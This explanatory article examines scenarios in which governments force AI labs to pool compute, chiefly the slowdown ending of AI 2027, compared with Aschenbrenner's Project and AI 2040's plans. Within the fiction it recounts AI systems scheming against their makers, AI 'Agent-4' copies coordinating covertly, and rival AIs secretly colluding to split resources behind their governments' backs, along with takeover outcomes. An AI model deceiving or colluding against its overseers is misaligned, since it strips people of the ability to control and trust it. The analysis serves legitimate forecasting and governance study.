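# Scenarios in which governments force AI labs to merge their compute

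## What a forced merger of AI labs means and what it is supposed to achieve

In some published forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), a government shuts down most of the leading AI projects in its country and transfers their computing power to a single company. The main example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might pass human ability by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The story has two endings, which split at a vote in October 2027. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether OpenBrain, the fictional leading American developer, should keep using an AI model that seems to be working against its makers. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down. The president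 then uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense, to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A similar merger in China, around the fictional company DeepCent, starts earlier and happens in both endings.

### How to read a scenario exercise

A scenario exercise works through one possible future in detail, either in writing or by playing it out, to test assumptions. Its makers do not claim that it is the only possible outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs by starting from the present day and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again.

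A probability forecast, by contrast, attaches a number to a claim, such as a hypothetical 20% chance that Washington merges its leading AI companies before 2030, and anyone can score it afterwards. A story has no such number for most of its events, and every added detail makes the whole less likely to come true. Eli Lifland, another co-author, discussed this trade-off in August 2026 in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the large points, including how far the government would involve itself, and then added details that they knew were individually improbable.

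Lifland also explained why they did not simply pick the most likely event at each step. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, an author who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A believable story therefore needs a few events that seem far-fetched on their own.

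*AI 2027* puts less weight on the American merger than on its large points, because the merger occurs only in the slowdown ending, which the authors thought less likely than the race ending. They added the slowdown ending partly to work out what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain of disaster than they were. They also state that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. *AI 2027* therefore gives no odds that a government will merge its AI companies, but it does claim that such a merger could happen and would help.

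In a war game, each player takes a role, such as a president or the head of a company, and decides only for that role, so no single person controls the outcome. In a written scenario, the same few people decide what every character does. If the company leaders give way to the president, it is because the writers judged that they would. The two kinds of exercise inform each other. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues list war games among their inputs in a summary that Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted there.

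### Compute, takeoff and the progress multiplier

Compute is the computing power of AI chips. Developers use it to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using very large amounts of data. They also use it for experiments that test research ideas before a full training run, and to run finished models, either for customers or in house, where the models may themselves do research. A chip running models for customers is not available for experiments, so two developers with equal compute can have very different amounts left for research.

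In the story, this competition for chips makes a merger attractive. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, and each copy thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. Yet the company's algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than they would with humans alone. It has more than enough AI researchers but too few chips to run their experiments.

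Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. A feedback loop drives takeoff, because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In *AI 2027*, going from automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) takes about a year.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the strength of the loop at a given moment with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI doing research than with humans alone. In their example, a multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, but it leaves out the growth of compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues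 attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, so a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the total rate of progress by only about a quarter.

The multiplier measures speed relative to human researchers, so progress can still slow down even when the multiplier is large. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality has halved every year under human researchers. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but only until the easy discoveries ran out. If humans would have reached the limits of the field in five to ten years, AI researchers would reach them in about 18 to 37 days.

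Takeoff speed can be estimated by dividing the time humans alone would need by the multiplier. In an example Lifland gave on AXRP, using numbers he only vaguely remembered, humans alone would need three years to get from one milestone to the next. If the AI available at that point gives a multiplier of 5, the step takes three fifths of a year. The forecast behind *AI 2027* held the supply of chips fixed in this calculation, but a merger changes that supply. The multiplier also does not measure what a merger adds, because it compares a developer that uses AI with the same developer without it, and extra chips would presumably help in both cases.

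### What counts as a forced merger

A frontier developer, or "lab", is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. In a forced merger, a state orders several frontier developers to transfer compute, and usually staff, to a single developer. That developer must gain control over what the chips do, though the original owners may keep legal title to them.

Outright nationalization is different from a forced merger. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) defines it as bringing private assets into state ownership. This can happen without a merger, since a state could buy every lab in the country and leave them competing as separate agencies. A merger can also happen without nationalization, as in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain buys the chips and the state buys nothing.

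Writers have used the term "soft nationalization" in conflicting ways. Cheng and Katzke introduced it for a process in which the US government gradually tightens its control over the labs through a series of policy levers. They list thirteen sets of levers, including oversight of daily operations, security rules, control over the allocation of compute, and shareholdings. They offered this process as an alternative to consolidation. Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted in a 2024 essay that a "Manhattan Project for AI" would bring all frontier research under the government, which Cheng and Katzke thought legally, politically and practically unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues, however, apply the term to a consolidation, describing their merger as "a form of soft nationalization".

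The conflict goes away if soft nationalization means state control through contracts, oversight bodies and orders, without ownership. The term then describes how a state controls a lab, while "merger" describes a change in the number of labs. The American case in *AI 2027* is both, because the companies' compute goes to OpenBrain and officials sit with executives on the committee that oversees it.

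The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) treats state control as a continuum, from mandatory reporting, through government permission for certain uses and releases, to classified development, government-directed capacity and, at the far end, formal seizure. It describes soft nationalization as already under way in the United States and hard nationalization as an option for a crisis. A forced merger has no fixed place on this continuum, because a government could take any of these steps, including seizure, with each lab separately and without merging them.

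Three neighbouring arrangements also fall outside the definition:

- In a new state-built project, the government puts up its own data centers and hires its own researchers. It may outbid the labs for people and chips, but no lab loses compute by order.
- In a voluntary merger, companies combine because they choose to. The American case in *AI 2027* comes close to this, since the heads of the trailing companies accept token payments and bring no lawsuits, in return for places in the merged project. It still counts as forced, because a presidential order closes their projects and moves the compute.
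- In state-brokered sharing of results, labs pass their findings to one another while each goes on running its own chips. The Chinese merger in *AI 2027* begins this way. It becomes a merger when the companies start dividing up tasks among one another's data centers under DeepCent's lead.

A state that buys priority time in a data center is a favoured customer, and the owner gets its chips back when the job is done, so this is not a forced merger. Kokotajlo and colleagues include something similar when the Department of Defense gives its contract with OpenBrain a high-priority rating, which puts the government's order ahead of other customers' orders. But if the state ordered a trailing lab's data center to run OpenBrain's experiments day and night, with no end date, that would amount to a forced merger of compute, because OpenBrain could use the chips for research as if it owned them.

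A state that takes shares in every lab but leaves them separate has not merged them. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) describes preliminary talks about AI companies handing equity to the US government, and compares such a stake with the nearly 10% the government holds in the chipmaker Intel, which came without board seats. A similar stake in each lab would give the government a claim on their profits, but no lab would have more chips for its experiments. Raising the stakes to 100% would be outright nationalization, but it would still not be a merger until the government told the labs to pool their compute.

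### The argument in five premises

Kokotajlo and colleagues tell a story and do not set out the case for merging as an explicit argument. In the story, OpenBrain has spent a month replacing its dangerous model with a safer and weaker one, DeepCent is catching up, and the Americans need "a way to protect their lead". A lead here is the time a rival would need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's present capability. For the merger to meet that need, the following would have to be true:

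1. The state can order the transfer, and the order takes effect in time to matter.
2. The transfer pools much more compute than the leading developer had before. The measure of this is the compute gain, the merged developer's compute divided by the leader's earlier compute; OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant compute rises from 20% to 50%, a gain of 2.5.
3. More compute makes research go faster.
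4. Merging costs less than it gains, once one counts the time, people and competing ideas that are lost along the way.
5. The gain becomes a lead that the merged developer can use, for instance to slow down and make its AI safe before a rival catches up.

These claims are supposed to imply that a state whose leading developer has a close rival abroad is better off merging its labs than leaving them separate.

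One premise can be false while others are true. A president might have clear legal power to move the chips but still cause a year of disorder in the data centers, which would make premise 1 true and premise 4 probably false. A merger might also bring in many chips that suit customer service but are poor for experiments. Premise 2 would then be technically true, but the merger would add little of the compute that premise 3 depends on. Because the conclusion needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together only about a 33% chance.

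Premise 5 also covers both speeding up takeoff and widening a lead, two aims that are easy to confuse. Suppose a leader and a rival advance at the same pace, with the rival six months behind, and a merger then doubles the leader's pace. Six months later, the leader has made a year's worth of progress and the rival half a year's, so the lead has grown from six months to twelve. The same merger has also made takeoff twice as fast for the leader.

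A faster takeoff and a longer lead can occur separately. If the rival steals each new model as soon as it exists, takeoff speeds up on both sides and the lead does not grow. If the state leaves its own labs alone and slows the rival through chip export controls or sabotage, the lead grows but the leader's takeoff does not speed up. Someone whose main fear is an AI that nobody can control will want the longer lead and see the faster takeoff as a drawback. A merger tends to produce both, unless the merged developer deliberately slows down. With a twelve-month lead, it could stop for eleven months and still be ahead, provided that the rival kept to its old pace and the people in charge were willing to stop.

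## The American and Chinese mergers in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI companies first, because DeepCent has too few chips to keep up with OpenBrain. The United States follows more than a year later, and only in the slowdown ending, after OpenBrain has used up its lead replacing a dangerous model. The Chinese merger takes about a year and works mainly by sending new chips to one place, while the American merger takes about a month and puts existing data centers under new control.

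### China: mid-2026 to August 2027

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. AI 2027 puts this at the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. New Huawei chips supply a little over half of the increase, and smuggled and legally imported foreign chips supply the rest. DeepCent does impressive work with the compute it has, but its models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best.

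The General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing. After hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the AI race, he begins what Kokotajlo and colleagues call the nationalization of Chinese AI research. AI 2027 describes the companies pooling researchers, data and chips under DeepCent's lead, but does not describe the state buying or seizing the companies.

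At first the companies share only ideas, since each is still finishing its own work. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and split tasks between their data centers. One campus might train a new model while another runs research experiments. Over a year, the best researchers from all the companies join the DeepCent-led group. They eventually move into guarded housing and offices at a new Centralized Development Zone, which the government creates at the Tianwan nuclear power plant to house a huge data center for DeepCent.

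In mid-2026, almost 50% of China's AI compute is working for the group, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone, rising to more than 90% by the end of the year. If the companies are still sharing only ideas, most of that 50% must be compute that members of the group own and run themselves, and DeepCent cannot yet decide how it is used. AI 2027 explains in a footnote why the mid-2026 figures are not higher. Much of the remaining compute runs recommendation systems for websites and social networks, or sits in many small clusters around the country. Some companies had already ordered chips for other purposes and do not want to give all of them to the national effort.

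Redirecting new chips concentrates compute quickly when the supply is growing fast. Suppose a country starts the year with 100 chips and ends it with 200, and 80 of the new ones go to a single site. That site then has 40% of the country's compute, without anyone moving an old chip or taking one from its owner. This is roughly what happens in AI 2027, where the zone has 40% of China's AI compute, or 2 million H100 equivalents, by February 2027.

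The zone also protects DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model, and the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return. They do little immediate damage, because China has cut the zone off from outside networks and divided it internally. But concentrating compute at one site also creates a single point of failure, which later forces DeepCent to work more cautiously.

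Even after pooling, DeepCent's chips are worse than OpenBrain's, so it needs more of them for the same work. They are also of several kinds, which are hard to connect efficiently. As a result, its training code is slower and fails more often. The stolen Agent-2 is good at solving this sort of problem, and within a month or two DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

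By August 2027, China's share of world compute has slipped to 10%, against 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together. AI 2027 says DeepCent now uses "almost all" of China's compute, but a footnote puts the share at 75%, with 60% of the national total in the zone and 15% used elsewhere for less important work. DeepCent therefore has between 7.5% and 10% of the world's compute. A year earlier, the whole group had about 6%, most of which DeepCent did not control.

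The merger leaves DeepCent well behind OpenBrain. In August it advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, and its progress multiplier is 10 against OpenBrain's 25. It has narrowed the gap from six months to two, but much of that gain came from theft. Its researchers started from a stolen copy of Agent-2, and its last spy passed on the design of the next model. China cannot get far ahead by pooling its compute, because it has only a tenth of the world's total and OpenBrain alone has twice as much.

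### The United States: February to November 2027

The American government first considers taking control of OpenBrain in February 2027, just before China steals Agent-2. OpenBrain shows the model to defense and security officials, who are most interested in its ability to hack. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, and a staffer writes a memo setting out the president's options, from carrying on as before to full nationalization. His advisers, technology industry leaders, argue that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He decides to wait and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense.

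The objection to nationalizing OpenBrain is that a company produces good research partly because the state does not run it. No one in the story answers this directly, but the eventual merger seems designed to avoid this problem, since OpenBrain keeps doing the research and buys the other companies' compute. Nationalizing OpenBrain in February also would not have given it more chips.

After the theft, the White House puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team. By May, everyone who works on its models needs a security clearance, and some of the same rules apply at its American competitors. These competitors are falling behind, and in July they release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. They ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but it is too late because OpenBrain already has the president's support. When the government later moves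 to take their data centers, they have little to bargain with except the ability to challenge the move in court.

The merger first appears in August 2027 as a contingency plan. AI systems now do most of OpenBrain's research, and officials worry that falling even six months behind could leave a country defenseless. The White House prepares in case China catches up. If necessary, it could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The Pentagon also draws up plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centers as a last resort. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, but that the government might buy them off by including them.

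In the race ending, nobody carries out this plan. In the slowdown ending, the October vote to slow down makes it necessary. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4, its dangerous model, use to coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers who specialize in alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. These researchers question isolated copies of the model about its earlier research, and the copies contradict each other, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

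Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, so it has trouble hiding a plot. It is also much worse at research. AI 2027 gives it a research multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain's algorithms now improve at less than a third of their former speed, while DeepCent, which was two months behind in October, has not slowed down.

In November the president negotiates with the other American companies. Their leaders want to keep their power and are less confident in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is. They agree to support the merger in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The president then uses the DPA to carry out the merger as a sale rather than a seizure.

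The sale depends on the companies' cooperation. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the companies could otherwise have gone to court or held out for enormous sums instead of token payments. Their leaders and much of their staff join OpenBrain, and an expanded Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The scenario therefore doesn't address whether the DPA would allow the transfer if a company fought it. It shows only that a legal fight is avoidable if all five company leaders choose a committee seat over a court case at about the same time.

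The figures imply that OpenBrain gets about three fifths of the other American companies' compute. American companies have 70% of the world's total. OpenBrain starts with 20% and gains 30 of the other 50 percentage points. The remaining 20 stay where they are because the chips are in small clusters, run critical applications, or would be too hard to gather and secure. According to another footnote, OpenBrain has its original 20% "in collaboration with a large cloud compute provider", so it presumably did not own all of its chips even before the merger.

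OpenBrain's share rises to 50% in both the August plan, which involves taking data centers, and the November deal, which involves buying compute from willing sellers. Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to assume that the owners' cooperation affects how legally and politically difficult the merger is, but not how large it is. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that Romeo Dean, another co-author, made the compute forecast, and that the team did much of that work early and carried it over into the story. Lifland thought they could adjust such numbers somewhat without changing the plot very much. It probably matters little to the outcome whether OpenBrain ends up with 45% or 55%, but getting the chips within a month matters much more because DeepCent is only weeks away from catching up.

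### From a regained lead to a deal with China

By December 2027, OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent, whose models are now about as capable. The merger has given OpenBrain five times as much compute as DeepCent, up from twice as much. The five-to-one ratio counts all of China's compute as DeepCent's. If DeepCent still had only the 75% that the August footnote suggests, the ratio would be nearly seven to one.

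Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a shortage of chips is harder to overcome at the end of 2027 than it was a few years earlier. When people did the research, a brilliant group with few chips could make up for the shortage with better ideas, as they think the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its V3 model. In their scenario, AI systems do all of the research on both sides by the end of 2027, so the country with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

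China's leaders fear that the Americans will soon be too far ahead to catch, and they consider going to war if they cannot get both countries to slow down. The American merger was supposed to protect the country's lead, but it has also given China a reason to attack before that lead grows. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but nothing comes of it because neither government trusts the other to comply.

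The table follows OpenBrain's position through the months before and after the merger, in the slowdown ending.

| Month in the story | OpenBrain's share of world compute | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 20% | 25 | 10 | OpenBrain, by two months |
| October 2027, with Agent-4 | 20% | 70 | not given | OpenBrain, by two months |
| November 2027, with Safer-1 | 50% | 20 | not given | OpenBrain, by a shrinking margin |
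| December 2027 | 50% | not given | not given | Neither |
| February 2028 | not given | 200 | 150 | OpenBrain, slightly |

OpenBrain regains its lead gradually. In January 2028 it has Safer-2, which is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October but, its researchers believe, has the right goals. In February it has Safer-3, whose AI R&D progress multiplier is 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. The difference is modest given that OpenBrain has five times as much compute. AI 2027 calls such estimates "highly uncertain".

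AI 2027 attributes the new lead to OpenBrain's "massive compute advantage", but other events in the story contribute to it. American cyberattacks, and the precautions DeepCent takes against them, slow China's progress by about 25% in December and 40% by February. The larger pool of chips may make these attacks more effective, since OpenBrain can run hundreds of thousands of AI agents to plan and carry them out. Hundreds of alignment researchers also join OpenBrain in the month after the merger, some of them perhaps from the five closed projects. It is hard to tell how much of the lead would remain if OpenBrain had the extra compute but did not attack DeepCent.

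The president uses the lead to race for a decisive victory, and both countries start building robots and weapons in large numbers. By April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any human in every field. The race ends in July with a deal that the two countries' AI systems largely negotiate between themselves. DeepCent's newest model secretly tells Safer-4 that it does not care about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer for its cooperation. The American side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent's model gets the rest.

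The two systems also write a peace treaty for the public, and Safer-4 reports the whole arrangement to the White House. Under the treaty, both countries replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, whose main task is to enforce the agreement. The American lead gives the United States the bargaining power to get better terms, but by then human diplomats no longer do most of the negotiating.

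### The race ending, without an American merger

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and never needs its competitors' chips. In November 2027, when the merger happens in the other ending, OpenBrain already has Agent-5, which is far better at AI research than the best humans. DeepCent falls from two months behind OpenBrain to three. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the US president refuses because he thinks he is winning. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field.

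The merger does not cause the fast takeoff in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's lead grows faster in the ending where it has 20% of the world's compute and a dangerous model than in the one where it has 50% and a safer model. The extra chips make up for some of the speed OpenBrain lost by shutting down Agent-4, but they do not put it ahead of where it would have been if it had kept racing, at least in the first few months.

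The American and Chinese systems also make a deal in this ending, in 2029. The deal is a fraud because neither system has the goals its makers intended, and the AI they design together later kills almost everyone. The two endings differ so much because the American AI is safe in only one of them. The American merger helps only indirectly, by letting OpenBrain make up the time it lost making a safe model.

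AI 2027 leaves out the two cases that would separate the effect of the merger from the effect of the vote. In one, OpenBrain would slow down without getting more compute, and in the other it would keep Agent-4 and take over its competitors' chips. If DeepCent overtook OpenBrain in the first case, that would support the claim that a slowdown needs a merger. If OpenBrain recovered anyway through cyberattacks and better alignment research, the merger would look much less important. Kokotajlo and colleagues could make either outcome believable, so the plot they chose is evidence of little more than their judgment.

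Lifland said on AXRP that the team tried for a while to find a version of the slowdown ending that would still turn out well if solving alignment took longer than two or three months. They had trouble writing one that seemed realistic because the geopolitical assumptions became too hard to believe. In the published version, OpenBrain's leaders never have enough time to be confident that their AI is safe, and they get lucky. So even with half of the world's compute, the merged company has very little room for delay.

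Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is better than racing, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in either ending, so the merger is not necessarily advice. They promised separate policy recommendations that would be "quite different". In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls the least bad plan it knows of.

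### How the dated predictions compare with events

AI 2027 sets the American merger in November 2027, but the first steps of the Chinese merger should already have happened. If the scenario were exactly right, by October 2026 China would have a system for sharing research between its AI companies, a new zone at Tianwan, and a policy of sending most new AI chips there, though its companies would not yet have finished merging.

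*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the story with events up to the end of 2025, before either merger begins. The AI Futures Project has since updated its forecasts of AI progress twice, but it lists no second grading among its posts up to October 2, 2026. The Chinese merger remains an ungraded and unconfirmed prediction.

Chinese companies could share research ideas under government pressure without outsiders finding out, but a site that received more than 80% of the country's new AI chips would be much harder to hide. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that major data centers are "hard to miss". The prediction of a Chinese merger would clearly have failed if the companies were still training rival models on separate chips in mid-2027. Separate new models from several of them in mid-2026 would not show that it had failed, because in the story they are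 still finishing their own projects then.

The dates may also have been too early because AI has advanced more slowly than the story predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story, on the measures they could quantify. Governments in the story act because AI is getting better, so slower progress should delay their decisions. At 65% of the original pace, counting from publication in April 2025, the events of mid-2026 would happen around March 2027, and the American merger would move from November 2027 to about April 2029. The absence of a Chinese merger by October 2026 would then be only weak evidence against a later one.

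That adjustment is rough. Averaging all the predictions without first grouping them by subject gives 75% and would move the dates less. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so their own adjusted estimate placed the story's year-long takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A government might also act before the technology forces it to, or long afterwards.

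They also found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. This supports the American merger scenario's assumption that there will be a great deal of compute to pool, but it does not show that one company would have 20% of the world's total or that its American competitors would have enough to raise that to 50%.

The leading American companies were closer together than Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it in late 2025, but the two estimated the real lead at zero to two months. This makes the November deal harder to believe. In the story, the leaders of the five trailing companies accept token payments after they have clearly fallen behind. A company that was only a month behind, or ahead in some areas, would have more reason to fight the order and to ask why its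 compute should go to a competitor. The president would also have to decide which company to build the merger around, whereas in the story OpenBrain's clear lead makes it the obvious choice.

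## Other scenarios and war games with a state takeover, and some without

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government-led merger ten months before *AI 2027* appeared. He expected one mainly because he thought that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no government would let a chief executive control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Pooling chips was a lesser reason. Other writers have since imagined state projects with stronger safeguards or more sabotage, and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now recommends a plan in which no labs merge.

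### Aschenbrenner's Project

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner describes a government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and allied democracies join. The leading labs merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

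Aschenbrenner doubts that the government will need to own the labs or put their researchers on the military payroll. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud companies. Contracts alone would amount to soft nationalization, but he also wants officials to have time to build "a functioning merged lab". He names no law that would compel a reluctant company to join. His precedent is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments did not require any company to give up its chips, so they are weak evidence that a company would do so.

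Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027 and the Project to be running by 2028 at the latest. He expects AI to take over AI research in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to follow by 2030. His merger therefore comes before the fastest part of takeoff, whereas the American merger in *AI 2027* comes in the middle of it.

He thinks earlier is better, because officials will need a couple of years to learn the subject, tighten security and combine the labs. He cites the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, believed that slow officials had delayed the work by at least a year. The whole takeoff in *AI 2027* would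 be over in that time.

Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how much the merger itself would speed up research, but he accepts that pooling compute is useful, since he wants the Project to use every AI chip it can find. He expects AI to fit ten years of progress into one, which is roughly a progress multiplier of 10. That speedup comes from about a hundred million AI systems doing research, which a private lab with enough chips could also run.

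He is more specific about how a merger would help the leader use its lead. Competing labs may all want to stop and check that their AI is safe, but each will fear that the others will carry on. They can use some of their lead over China to work on safety only if they coordinate, and a merger leaves one developer to persuade instead of several. This argument works even if the extra compute doesn't speed up research, but it requires China to be some way behind and unable to steal the latest model.

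Aschenbrenner says that security alone would justify a government project. But his argument mainly supports guards, background checks and help from the intelligence agencies, and the government could provide these to each lab separately. Protecting five labs would cost more than protecting one, and more people would know the secrets, so security is a reason to prefer a merger, but a weaker one than he suggests.

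He admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent, and complains that hardly anyone has worked out how to organize one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) took up that problem in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Her report assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable, and asks how to make the project less dangerous.

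Her most important proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block training of a new model. The project would have to present evidence of safety at set checkpoints before continuing, and either its leaders or its technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. By contrast, many members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* have a personal stake in winning the race, and nobody outside the committee can overrule them.

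Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to report on a model's dangerous abilities whenever its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows by a certain factor. When she wrote, that factor was 2 in OpenAI's safety framework, 4 in Anthropic's and 6 in Google DeepMind's. If a merger gave a developer 2.5 times as much compute, as in *AI 2027*, and the developer put all of the increase into its next training run without changing its algorithms, it would have to report under OpenAI's rule but not under the other two. She doesn't estimate how long her checkpoints would take, but any delay would offset some of the speed gained from the merger.

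### Plan B, a merger aimed at China

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States faces a choice in 2029 among several ways of handling AI. The main story follows Plan A, which the authors recommend. Shorter sketches follow the alternatives, and one of these, Plan B, includes a merger. Hamamoto (2026) describes Plan B in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario.

The president announces an American-led coalition and treats countries that refuse to join as adversaries. The major American labs combine their staff, compute and algorithms in one project that the president ultimately controls. Hamamoto mentions no legal power behind this merger and no bargain with the companies. Other governments ask how they can check that the United States is keeping its promises, but Washington won't let foreign inspectors into its data centers. Cyberattacks on China give way to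 physical sabotage. By 2031 the president's advisers are pressing for one of two bad options, handing control to the AI systems or escalating toward war.

Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, estimated how long takeoff would last under each plan, from AI that can automate coding to AI that could seize power. He estimated about one year for an all-out race between the labs. For Plan B, the plan with the merged project, he estimated about two years if the United States relies on cyberattacks and about three if it also uses physical attacks. Plan B's takeoff is slower by design, because the purpose of sabotaging China is to gain time for work on safety.

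These estimates can't isolate the effect of the merger. Lifland defined Plan B by its sabotage of China, and a government could carry out that sabotage while leaving its own labs separate. He also said he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers.

Five of the authors also estimated the chance that each plan would happen, and their figures for Plan B ranged from 8% to 15%. These figures are the closest the team has come to giving odds on an American merger, but they aren't the odds of a merger itself, because the United States might sabotage China without merging its labs, or merge them for some other reason. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors explained that the alternatives to Plan A, including Plan B, got less detail and deliberately ended without a definite outcome.

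Under Plan C in *AI 2040*, the leading lab slows down for a short time to work on safety. For the rest of the story, *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain absorbs its competitors. According to Hamamoto, the team calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan"; Plan D is the all-out race. They think a few months is too little time for small, hurried safety teams. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put the chance that AI takes over against human wishes at about 70% under Plan C, while their colleague Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 20%. These estimates cover Plan C as a whole, so they don't show how much the merger itself raises or lowers the risk.

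### Plan A, a slowdown with many developers

Plan A begins with a deal between the United States and China in 2029. Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to know where the other's chips are. Owners of large data centers and their suppliers declare their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute. In the meantime, existing models keep running, but nobody may start training a new one. Each side fits the other's data centers with devices that would reveal any new training. Most of the world then joins the agreement.

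Research resumes in 2030. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models, but only in licensed data centers that both governments can audit. A shared ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and the two countries raise it at the same time. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and also did some writing for Plan A.

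The companies must also publish almost all their research. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* that they should be open about "everything but the model weights". Dozens of companies in many countries catch up, because they can read how the leaders trained their models and the ceiling stops the leaders from pulling away. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and progress pauses while researchers work on alignment. A careful move toward superintelligence begins in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived around 2030.

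Plan A requires at least as much state power over chips as a forced merger. Governments decide where the chips go and what their owners may do with them. But the owners stay separate, and no developer ends up with a larger pool of compute for its own research. Anyone who claims that only a merger could bring the labs under control therefore has to explain why licensing and inspection would fail.

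Plan A also prefers progress from more training compute to progress from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data center but can't recall a leaked algorithm. The merged OpenBrain in *AI 2027* does nearly the reverse, running AI researchers on its extra chips to find better algorithms sooner.

The team never recommended the merger in *AI 2027*, so Plan A does not reverse its position. Its members want to spread power partly because, when all labs publish their methods, rival labs and outside auditors can raise the alarm about a dangerous model, and it becomes hard for anyone to train a secret loyalty into one. They also fear that a president or chief executive with sole control of an obedient superintelligence could become a dictator. A longer lead would not remove that danger, because it remains even if a merger goes smoothly and the AI does exactly what it is told.

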